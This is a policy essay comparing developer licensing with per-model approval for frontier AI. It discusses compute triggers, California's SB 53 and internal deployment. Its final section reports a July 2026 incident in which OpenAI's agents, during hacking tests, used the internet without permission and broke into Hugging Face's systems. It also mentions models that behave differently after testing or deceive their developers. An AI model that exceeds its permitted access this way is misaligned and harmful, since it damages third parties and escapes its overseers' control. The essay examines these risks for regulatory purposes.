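# Licensing the developer or approving the model: what each covers and misses in frontier AI

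## Two ways to license frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, though each law that regulates such models sets its own threshold. Only a few companies train them. Governments worry most that these models could help with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks, or escape their operators' control. One common response to dangers of this size is to forbid an activity unless an authority permits it, which the authority does for those who meet its conditions. For frontier AI, a government can license the company that builds the models, or it can approve each model individually.

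Both approaches have precedents. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that American law regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, while drug rules apply primarily to each product. They favor regulating frontier AI more like banking. How well either precedent fits depends a good deal on what happens to a model from the start of training through its use.

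### How a frontier model comes into use

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Gregory Smith, 2024) divides the development of frontier AI into three stages: hardware, training and deployment. The developer first needs a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which it owns or rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Training starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them using a vast amount of data until the network can write software or pass a bar exam. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, including a thief who copies them, can run the model and change it.

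The usual measure of a training run is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many laws and bills set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain that compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. They also caution that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a threshold can stop matching the danger lawmakers had in mind.

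Once training ends, the developer can use the model on its own code and research without offering it to anyone else, which is called internal deployment. If the developer releases the model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights, which nobody can then recall. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, and Smith gives Meta's Llama family as an example.

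Outsiders can make new models from existing ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with far less compute than the original training took. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Merging combines several models into one. A model made by any of these methods is called a derivative. Many companies never train a model at all. A deployer uses another company's model in its own product or operations, often with extra software that lets the model search the web, send email or run code.

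### Permission, registration and disclosure

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a license as authorization for an activity that the law otherwise prohibits. Some of the AI proposals it describes would license companies or practitioners, while others would require approval to develop or deploy particular systems. The first kind, a firm license, permits a company to develop frontier AI and imposes continuing duties covering all its conduct, including how it secures its computers and what it does with models that customers never see. Model approval is permission to train, use or release one particular model.

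An authority that approves models must decide when developers need to seek approval. It could require approval before training, before internal use or only before release, but if it waits until release, it will miss anything that goes wrong earlier. It must also decide when a changed model needs a new approval, because developers update their models often and, as Guha and colleagues note, an update can alter a model's behaviour and risks.

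A government can both license developers and approve individual models. Before the US Food and Drug Administration licenses a vaccine, it reviews the studies of that vaccine and sometimes inspects the manufacturer. A hybrid regime for AI similarly places duties on the company as a whole and gives it further duties for each model.

Registration is a weaker requirement than licensing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines it as a requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in the life of a country. The registry Hadfield proposes for frontier models would confidentially collect information about the amount of compute and the data behind each model, the tests its developer has run and the risks the developer knows about. The developer would not have to meet any standard or pass any test.

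The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hadfield would also require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, so that the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. A registry with that power is partway to model approval. The US pesticide system is called registration but works as full approval. The Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before allowing it, and Guha and colleagues count the system as a license in practice. Whether an official can refuse permission therefore matters more than what a scheme is called.

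Under a disclosure law, the developer must publish or report certain facts, but no official can refuse it permission to go ahead, whatever those facts are. The central document in most such laws is a safety framework, the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models.

### The first proposals and the laws that followed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing in testimony to the US Senate in 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law. Under the framework, companies that develop models like GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. These conditions apply mostly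 to the firm, although it would also have to register information about its models. Smith's scheme of January 2024 instead requires a separate license for each stage. Microsoft would need one for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also describes simpler versions, such as a single license that the developer obtains before it begins and must maintain throughout. He objects to licensing deployment alone because a foreign competitor could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before anyone had applied to release it.

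Congress did not enact the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. The same two senators later introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems for testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. This moves the emphasis from the firm to the model.

Most of the laws now in force require no prior permission. The EU's AI Act does not require a developer to get a license before releasing a general-purpose model. Neither do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until the start of 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, found that the stricter state proposals failed, while the ones that became law stay close to what the industry already does. At the federal level, Taft's *President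 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the June 2026 executive order stating that its voluntary review scheme must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

But two months after that order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified. If so, American developers faced a form of model approval that no statute had created.

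### Trigger, duty and sanction

These rules each have a trigger, a duty and a sanction. The trigger is the fact that brings a company or model under the rule, such as annual spending, training compute or release. The duty is what the rule then requires. The sanction is what the state can do to a company that fails in its duty, and the two designs differ most here. Under a firm license, the state can withhold the company's permission to operate. Under model approval, it can withhold permission to use one model, while the company continues its other work. Withdrawing a firm license would stop a developer's dangerous work, but it could also cut off every customer who relies on its older, safer models, so a regulator might well hesitate to do it. Refusing to approve one model is easier, but it does less about a company whose problem is careless management.

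A law can use a model to determine which developers it covers without limiting their duties to that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and would then govern the developer's risky activities in general, including some unrelated to that model. Their sample trigger, by contrast, depends only on the firm and covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

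California has passed a law of roughly this kind. Under the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, the company's internal governance and the risks of using its models in-house. These duties apply even before a model is released, and they cover internal use even though the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The developer must also publish a report on each model before or at release, so the law is a hybrid that places duties on the developer both as a company and for each model. Each violation carries a civil penalty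 of up to $1 million, but the law doesn't require developers to hold a permission that the state could refuse or revoke.

A coverage gap is a source of risk that no trigger covers, or that a trigger covers but no duty addresses. SB 53 has both kinds. No trigger currently covers models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier, though the legislature stated in the act that these may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. The second kind of gap arises when a young company with little revenue trains a model above the compute threshold. The company is a frontier developer, so it must report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each model it releases. But it doesn't have to set out how it protects unreleased weights, because that duty applies only to large developers.

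### One imaginary developer

Suppose a company, Alder, has just finished its strongest model. It has not released the model and keeps the weights on its own servers, but its engineers use the model every day. An earlier, weaker frontier model is already on the market with open weights. A stranger has fine-tuned a copy of it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and an accounting firm has used the original to build an assistant for its clients. Abroad, a rival has trained a model about as good as Alder's best. We can use these cases to compare two simple designs: a firm license that applies to any company above a certain level of AI spending, and a model approval that the developer must obtain before release.

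The firm license covers Alder's unreleased model because the license's duties apply to everything the company does. Model approval doesn't cover it, because Alder hasn't asked to release anything. A stricter version that required approval before training or internal use would cover the model, but it would also involve officials in the company's daily research.

A licensing authority can require developers to protect model weights with access controls and staff vetting from the start. It can extend these requirements to secrets that belong to no single model, such as a new training method. Model approval can also carry security conditions, but if it comes only at release, the weights will have been open to theft since training.

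Model approval is strongest at covering risks from the released model. Officials can test the model for a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and refuse to approve it. A developer license offers less protection here, because a company with sound procedures and honest managers may still misjudge a model. Unless the license requires a test of each model, no outsider checks it before release.

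The stranger's copy is harder to regulate. The stranger spends far too little to need a firm license, and approval helps only if the law treats the copy as a new model and somebody applies. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is one example of how a law might define a new model. Bullock and colleagues record that, under its final text, a fine-tuned version counted as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so a cheap alteration would not have counted. Officials have a better chance earlier, when they decide whether Alder may publish the weights, because they can then ask what strangers are likely to do with them.

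The accounting firm deploys a model but does not train one, so a developer license affects it only through the terms Alder must write into its contracts or conditions of use. Approval covers the model inside the assistant but not the software around it, and Guha and colleagues warn that added tools and new ways of prompting can raise a model's capabilities after the authorities have assessed it. Closing that gap would require a rule on the deployer or on the use.

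If the foreign rival has no office, staff or servers in Alder's country, a firm license gives the government little control over how the rival builds or guards its models. Approval gives it more control, since a government can keep an unapproved model off its market no matter who made it. Hadfield would enforce registration the same way, through the buyers. This method works on businesses that buy openly, but if the rival publishes its weights, anyone willing to break the rule can download them at home.

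## Does the risk lie in the model or in the company?

The main argument for regulating AI companies instead of their models comes from a 2025 paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan, which compares AI developers to banks. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball became a White House adviser after writing the paper. By July 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), so he now works for a company the proposal would cover.

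The paper argues that a company's own characteristics should bring it under regulation, and that the rules should then address all of its risky activities. It does not propose a license, and it leaves open how strict the rules should be. They could require as little as publishing safety information, or as much as the rules for nuclear plants, which need operating licenses and face continuous inspection.

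### What training compute misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. It would have required the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", including mass casualties and damage above $500 million. No research had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. Most supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics replied that computing gets cheaper, so the threshold would eventually catch models far behind the frontier. An amendment then added a second condition that the training compute had to cost at least $100 million.

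In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Two changes in the technology explain the mismatch. First, developers used to spend about 99 percent of training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet. By 2025, observers estimated that later training took 10 to 20 percent, and some of these later methods improve a model a great deal for the compute they use. Second, a reasoning model does better when it has more computing power to work on a question, and none of that power counts as training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the possible error with a capability that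 would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training but may take only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference when it runs.

Even counting a model's training compute is hard. If a company uses one model to write practice problems for another, it is unclear whether the compute used to write them counts toward the second model's total. It is also unclear how to count a training run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. A law can settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and a developer near the threshold will prefer whichever method keeps its total low.

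These objections are sound, but they don't all count against regulating models. A small model like o1-mini escapes only if each model has to reach the threshold on its own. If a law covered all of a developer's models once one of them passed 10^26 FLOP, o1-mini would be covered once OpenAI had trained a model that large. Compute may also be good enough for initial screening. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, and that measured capabilities and risk estimates should inform that decision. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) would use compute at most as an easy way to find developers that may deserve a closer look.

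### Risks that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan use examples like the following to argue that rules about models will miss some of the most dangerous things a company can do. A developer might fail to protect a new training algorithm, and a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models of its own without touching the developer's models. A developer might also hire a saboteur it never properly vetted, or quietly abolish the safety committee whose job was to prevent such failures.

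Model approval can cover part of this ground. Under the approval scheme in Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), officials would verify a company's security before letting it start training a large model. But this check concerns only one model. A secret algorithm may be used in several models, or in none yet, and a company can dissolve its committee a month after the officials leave. Duties to protect secrets and maintain internal controls have to bind the company all the time, so the case for company-wide duties is convincing here.

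*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about outside audits. It argues that auditors should examine the whole organization, because testing models in isolation can't establish whether the organization's governance and security work. This support isn't fully independent, since Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's 48 authors.

Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. An official who tested each alone could reasonably approve both, yet together they might help someone make a weapon. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them took much compute to train.

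An approval authority could respond by testing combinations of models, but a company with 20 models has 190 possible pairs. Only the company knows which of them it runs together, so it makes sense for the company to assess them. That doesn't help when a customer connects models from two different developers, because neither developer controls the result. The premise is therefore right about models that one company runs together, but it barely applies to combinations that outsiders make.

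### When a changed model becomes a new one

Under model approval, this question comes up every time a developer changes a model. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were already updating their models' weights almost weekly, to add features or fix faults. If every change needs approval, trivial applications will swamp the regulator. If only large changes need it, somebody must define "large", and a small change to the software around a model may matter more than a big change to its weights.

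Ball and Ramakrishnan would sidestep the question. A company would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and which tests it had run. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

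Regulating the company works well for disclosure but less well for a veto, because an official who orders a company to stop using a model has to specify which model and whether the order covers a slightly altered copy. The words "major" and "substantial" also need definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities will stay difficult under their approach, which removes only the difficulty of drawing lines between models.

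Drug regulators have an easier problem because a molecule stays the same after approval. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the law helped to create the unit that drug regulators work with, through categories such as the "investigational new drug". Legislators could write a similar definition for AI models, though it would be cruder and would need frequent revision.

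### The billion-dollar trigger

To meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, a developer must have spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one. Research counts only if it is on advanced models that are trained on broad data and intended, or foreseeably able, to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems.

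Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators will find budgets easier to follow than training methods. A company also knows its budget before it trains anything, so its duties can start early. Startups stay exempt, and a regulator with few experts can concentrate on a short list of firms.

A developer might try to split its research among subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Courts and agencies have dealt with this tactic before. A court can "pierce the veil" of a company, disregarding its separate legal existence and holding its owners responsible. Bank regulators look at whether several companies are under common control, and labor law has a test for whether nominally separate companies are really one enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be especially obvious in AI because so few companies could credibly claim to be at the frontier. This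 reply is persuasive for subsidiaries but weaker for an independent laboratory that develops a training method with its own money and sells it to several developers, since nobody controls both the laboratory and its customers.

A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball himself estimated that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. If that holds for development costs, a capability that costs $1 billion to build this year will cost $100 million next year, and a company that spends no more than that will be exempt. Distillation speeds this up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. It adds that distillation can't directly advance the frontier, because it requires a better model to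 copy. Small companies that rely on it will therefore stay behind the leaders, but their models could still be capable enough to help someone make a pathogen.

Bommasani and colleagues call generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" for this reason. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. They also object to measures such as head count, which could exempt OpenAI while covering a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. The billion-dollar trigger avoids that problem because it measures spending on general-purpose AI research, but it would still miss a capable developer with a small budget.

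Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest that a second set of rules for companies might work if a manageable number of firms made such models, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Governments might then have to restrict the possession and use of powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They also recommend a very large investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models.

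They fall back on the argument that the frontier would still need its own rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. That is reasonable, and such rules may be enough for a risk such as a model that deceives its developer, but they aren't enough for biological weapons, because the tenth company to reach a dangerous capability can do as much harm as the first.

### Approving models like drugs or aircraft

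In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Salvador uses this story to introduce a proposal for AI. The story shows the main attraction of approval, which is that the company has to produce its evidence before anyone gets hurt.

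Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run tests and can veto its plans based on the results. Since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, the company tests more than it otherwise would. The company also expects to need approval for its next product, so it has a reason to behave well even when its current products are selling. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which rich technology companies can add to their annual budgets.

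Salvador bases the scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A company that plans to train a model above a high compute threshold first applies for authorization. The company describes the model, estimates how the model's capabilities will develop during training, and shows that its own security is adequate. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the company may deploy it and what safety measures must continue afterward.

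Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument does not rule out that some dangerous abilities lie in the model itself and show up in a test. For example, a test can examine directly whether a model can find and exploit flaws in power grid software, while good management at the company that built it is only indirect evidence. If the model fails, the authority can refuse to approve it while the company keeps operating, so the threat of refusal is more credible than a threat to revoke the company's license.

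The people who have most closely studied approving AI models the way regulators approve drugs have serious doubts about it. For Carpenter and Ezell, the biggest problems are enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of an AI catastrophe. Drug trials look for fairly well-known harms, such as liver damage, in samples large enough to estimate how often they occur. AI testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, much as the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis failed to include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during testing and differently afterward.

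An unapproved model still poses a risk because a thief can copy and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf fairly safely. Salvador also lists unauthorized use inside the company and the possibility that a compute threshold will select the wrong models among the scheme's main challenges. So a leading proposal for model approval has the same weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in SB 1047.

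Another worry is that approval could take too long. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, defend approval before training, before the release of weights and before outsiders get access over the internet, but they warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary, says the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. An AI regulator could do similar harm by holding back a model that helps doctors or defends computer networks.

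Licensing companies would spare developers the wait before each release, but it wouldn't necessarily be quicker or cheaper overall, because it would require officials who understand the company's daily operations. Carpenter and Ezell report that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, revived the idea of approval in 2026 by suggesting a system like the FDA's for AI models. The technology industry and parts of the White House resisted it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order that followed in June made review voluntary. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed testing modeled on aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions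 his proposal and found that a competing plan from OpenAI depends on thresholds, measurement methods and assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

### Triggers based on cost or capability

SB 1047's condition that training compute cost at least $100 million would have kept the law from spreading to ordinary models as computing got cheaper. But a model also had to meet the bill's compute threshold, so the cost condition could only remove models from coverage and could not have brought in o1-mini.

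A threshold could also rise as the technology advances. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Legislators wouldn't have to revise the threshold as models grew, but small models that reason well would still not be covered.

Measuring capability directly is the most promising fix because it tests for the danger itself. But Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can only get final test results once the model exists. By then it is too late to impose duties on how the company secured its training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. A law can weaken that incentive by requiring tests of every model above a low compute threshold, whatever the developer expects to find. Compute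 would then determine only which developers must test, with any further duties depending on the results.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it also allows classification by evaluation or by a decision of the European Commission. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suspects that classification will in practice depend mostly on the compute threshold, because officials can't evaluate every general-purpose model and need some way to choose which ones to examine.

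| Trigger | When the developer can know it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small models that reason well |
| Cost of training | Before training | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Closeness to the largest model | Before training, if rivals' compute is known | Small models that reason well |
| Tested capability | During or after training | Dangers nobody tests for, and failures before the test |
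| Number of users | After release | Models used only inside the company |
| Annual AI spending | Before training | Capable companies with small budgets |

### One conclusion about triggers, another about duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan show that training compute shouldn't be the only trigger, and that a legislature can identify a large AI company more easily than it can define a dangerous model. They don't show that spending tracks danger much better than compute does. Much of the money is spent on compute, so a cheaper way to train models makes both measures less useful. A fixed dollar threshold will also become outdated. As budgets grow, companies well behind the frontier will spend more than $1 billion, just as critics expected ordinary models to pass 10^26 FLOP. The safest choice is probably a law with several triggers, any one of which is enough for it to apply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan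 allow for that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about duties is stronger because it doesn't depend on finding the right number. Whatever brings a company under the law, only a duty on the company can make it vet its staff, protect its algorithms and keep its safety committee. But the need for these duties is not an argument against others that apply to each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect a wider regime for the company to include some requirements about models. A legislator could accept all their premises and still require any company that spends $1 billion a year to get approval before it releases a model.

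## An unreleased model at OpenAI, July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model called Internal Model 1, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

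The main intrusion began around July 10 and lasted several days. The agents obtained some private data and many of Hugging Face's credentials, but they did not reach OpenAI's customer data. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21. In an update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

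Signs of trouble had appeared much earlier. OpenAI began training Internal Model 1 and several other research models in May and June, and by late May one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission. Whether a law could have helped therefore depends a good deal on when it would have applied.

### Approval at release, before use or before training

Approval at release would not have applied to Internal Model 1, which OpenAI didn't plan to release. It could have applied to Sol, but officials would most likely have examined the version customers get. After the incident, OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. Good results for the product would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same model would behave in an internal test with fewer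 safeguards.

This kind of approval burdens product releases but not research. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes prior approval, warns that it would delay releases and expose companies to shifting political judgments. It points out that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. A deadline for officials would limit the delay but could also make the requirement ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of a plan for mandatory government testing, under which the testers could not block a model and the developer could release it if they didn't finish in time.

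Approval before internal use would apply earlier, but legislators would have to decide whether a test counts as use. Internal Model 1 was being tested, not writing OpenAI's software, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a law that exempted tests would not cover the incident. But if tests also needed approval, the authority would have to decide before seeing the results it needs, probably including those from a test of hacking ability. The sensible solution is to approve the conditions for testing first and the model's use afterward.

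Conditions on testing might have made a difference here. OpenAI has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The main drawback of requiring approval before internal use is delay. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, but that such periods have since shortened. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. A month-long government review would have taken up most of that time. Anthropic's own review before internal use took 24 hours, so a quick review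 is possible, at least for people who already know the model. An outside authority would also have trouble telling when a company had skipped the review.

Approval before training would have had to come by early May. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing such approval in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, covering expected capabilities, security and testing plans. Eventually training runs might need permission, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes an early case for licensing development as well as release, and points out that developers already use models internally before release.

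Officials would have been judging OpenAI's plan, and the application would probably have looked sound because the company had tested and validated the isolated environment in which its agents worked. Officials could have required monitoring during training, which might have caught the agents in May. But they would have needed to review several research models from one company within two months, including some that might never have become useful. A compute threshold would reduce the number of applications, but it might have exempted this model. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public information isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP.

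### What a firm license could have required

A firm license would have applied throughout, whatever OpenAI called the activity. It also suits the kind of mistakes the company says it made. OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. The team that saw unauthorized internet access in late May did not get the warning to the people who needed it, and when OpenAI opened a related security incident on July 5, the leaders in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing. These failures concern how the company divides responsibility and passes on bad news, so a review of one model could easily have missed them.

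The license could have required OpenAI to monitor every test in which a capable model uses tools, to give someone the authority to stop a run, and to report to the government whenever a model gained access that the company had tried to deny it. If the license had imposed only a general duty to monitor internal use, OpenAI's existing monitoring might well have satisfied it, and an inspector would have had to notice that the monitoring left out one class of tests.

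OpenAI's response gives some idea of how much strict duties can slow a developer down. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A license could have required some of these precautions before the accident, and from OpenAI's competitors too. Without such a rule, a company that slows down for safety gives its rivals an advantage.

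The Institute for Law & AI recommends a smaller change in the same direction for California. The state currently requires incident reports only for models above its compute threshold. The institute would require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. The duty to report would then no longer depend on how much compute went into Internal Model 1.

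### How internal use differs from release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a model can be more dangerous inside the company than on the market. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through. Internally, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research and the users are employees.

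Access is also different inside the company. A customer sends requests through an interface that the developer meters and logs, while an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The model itself may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and give work to other models. Several models working together may behave in ways that no test of a single model would reveal.

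Companies also give internal models more important tasks. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's code, and Sam Altman has set OpenAI the goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An error in this work can affect later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model could poison the training data of its successors. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may hesitate to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since that would help competitors. The best models might then stay internal for longer.

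### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compare how four sets of rules treat internal use. The first is the EU's AI Act together with its code of practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show they comply with the Act. The others are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill in which Hawley and Blumenthal proposed testing before deployment.

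| Framework | Coverage of internal use | When the developer must look again | What officials can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably covered, but untested | After changes the developer considers material | A general account of safety processes, and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, but "extensively" has no definition | Every three months, and under the developer's own criteria | Risk summaries and some incidents |
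| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, but only with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | Covered, but the ban on unapproved deployment applies only outside the company | No clear rule for gradual change | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

One gap is that the rules don't clearly cover internal use. The federal bill would require developers to cooperate with the government's testing program, but it defines deployment as giving access to outsiders. A company that broke the rules with a purely internal model would therefore not violate the ban on deployment. California and New York require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define that term. For the EU, Kwon and Casper think internal use probably counts as putting a system into service.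 The Institute for Law & AI is less sure, and it concludes that Internal Model 1 could not by itself have triggered the EU's duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI did report the incident to EU officials, but it had a clearer duty to do so because Sol, a public model, was also involved.

Another gap is that a company may assess a model once and then keep changing it. Suppose it assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even though no single change looked important. The EU code requires an update when capabilities change materially, but it leaves that judgment largely to the developer. The two state laws also let developers decide which changes require disclosure, though the quarterly summaries provide a partial check. As with updates to released models, this problem is worse for model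 approval than for a firm license, which could require the company to log every significant change and let inspectors read the logs.

Officials also don't know which internal models exist. Customers, journalists and competitors can't spot faults in an internal model as they can in a public one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need to know a model's compute and capabilities to decide whether a law applies, but can't demand that information until they know it does. New York's register would identify the developers but not the models they run. A developer license would go further if it let officials inspect a company without first naming a model, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

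The public record gives little idea of how common these incidents are. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. State law may not have required OpenAI to report even this one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury or enormous damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and they doubt that the attack on Hugging Face clearly met every condition. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

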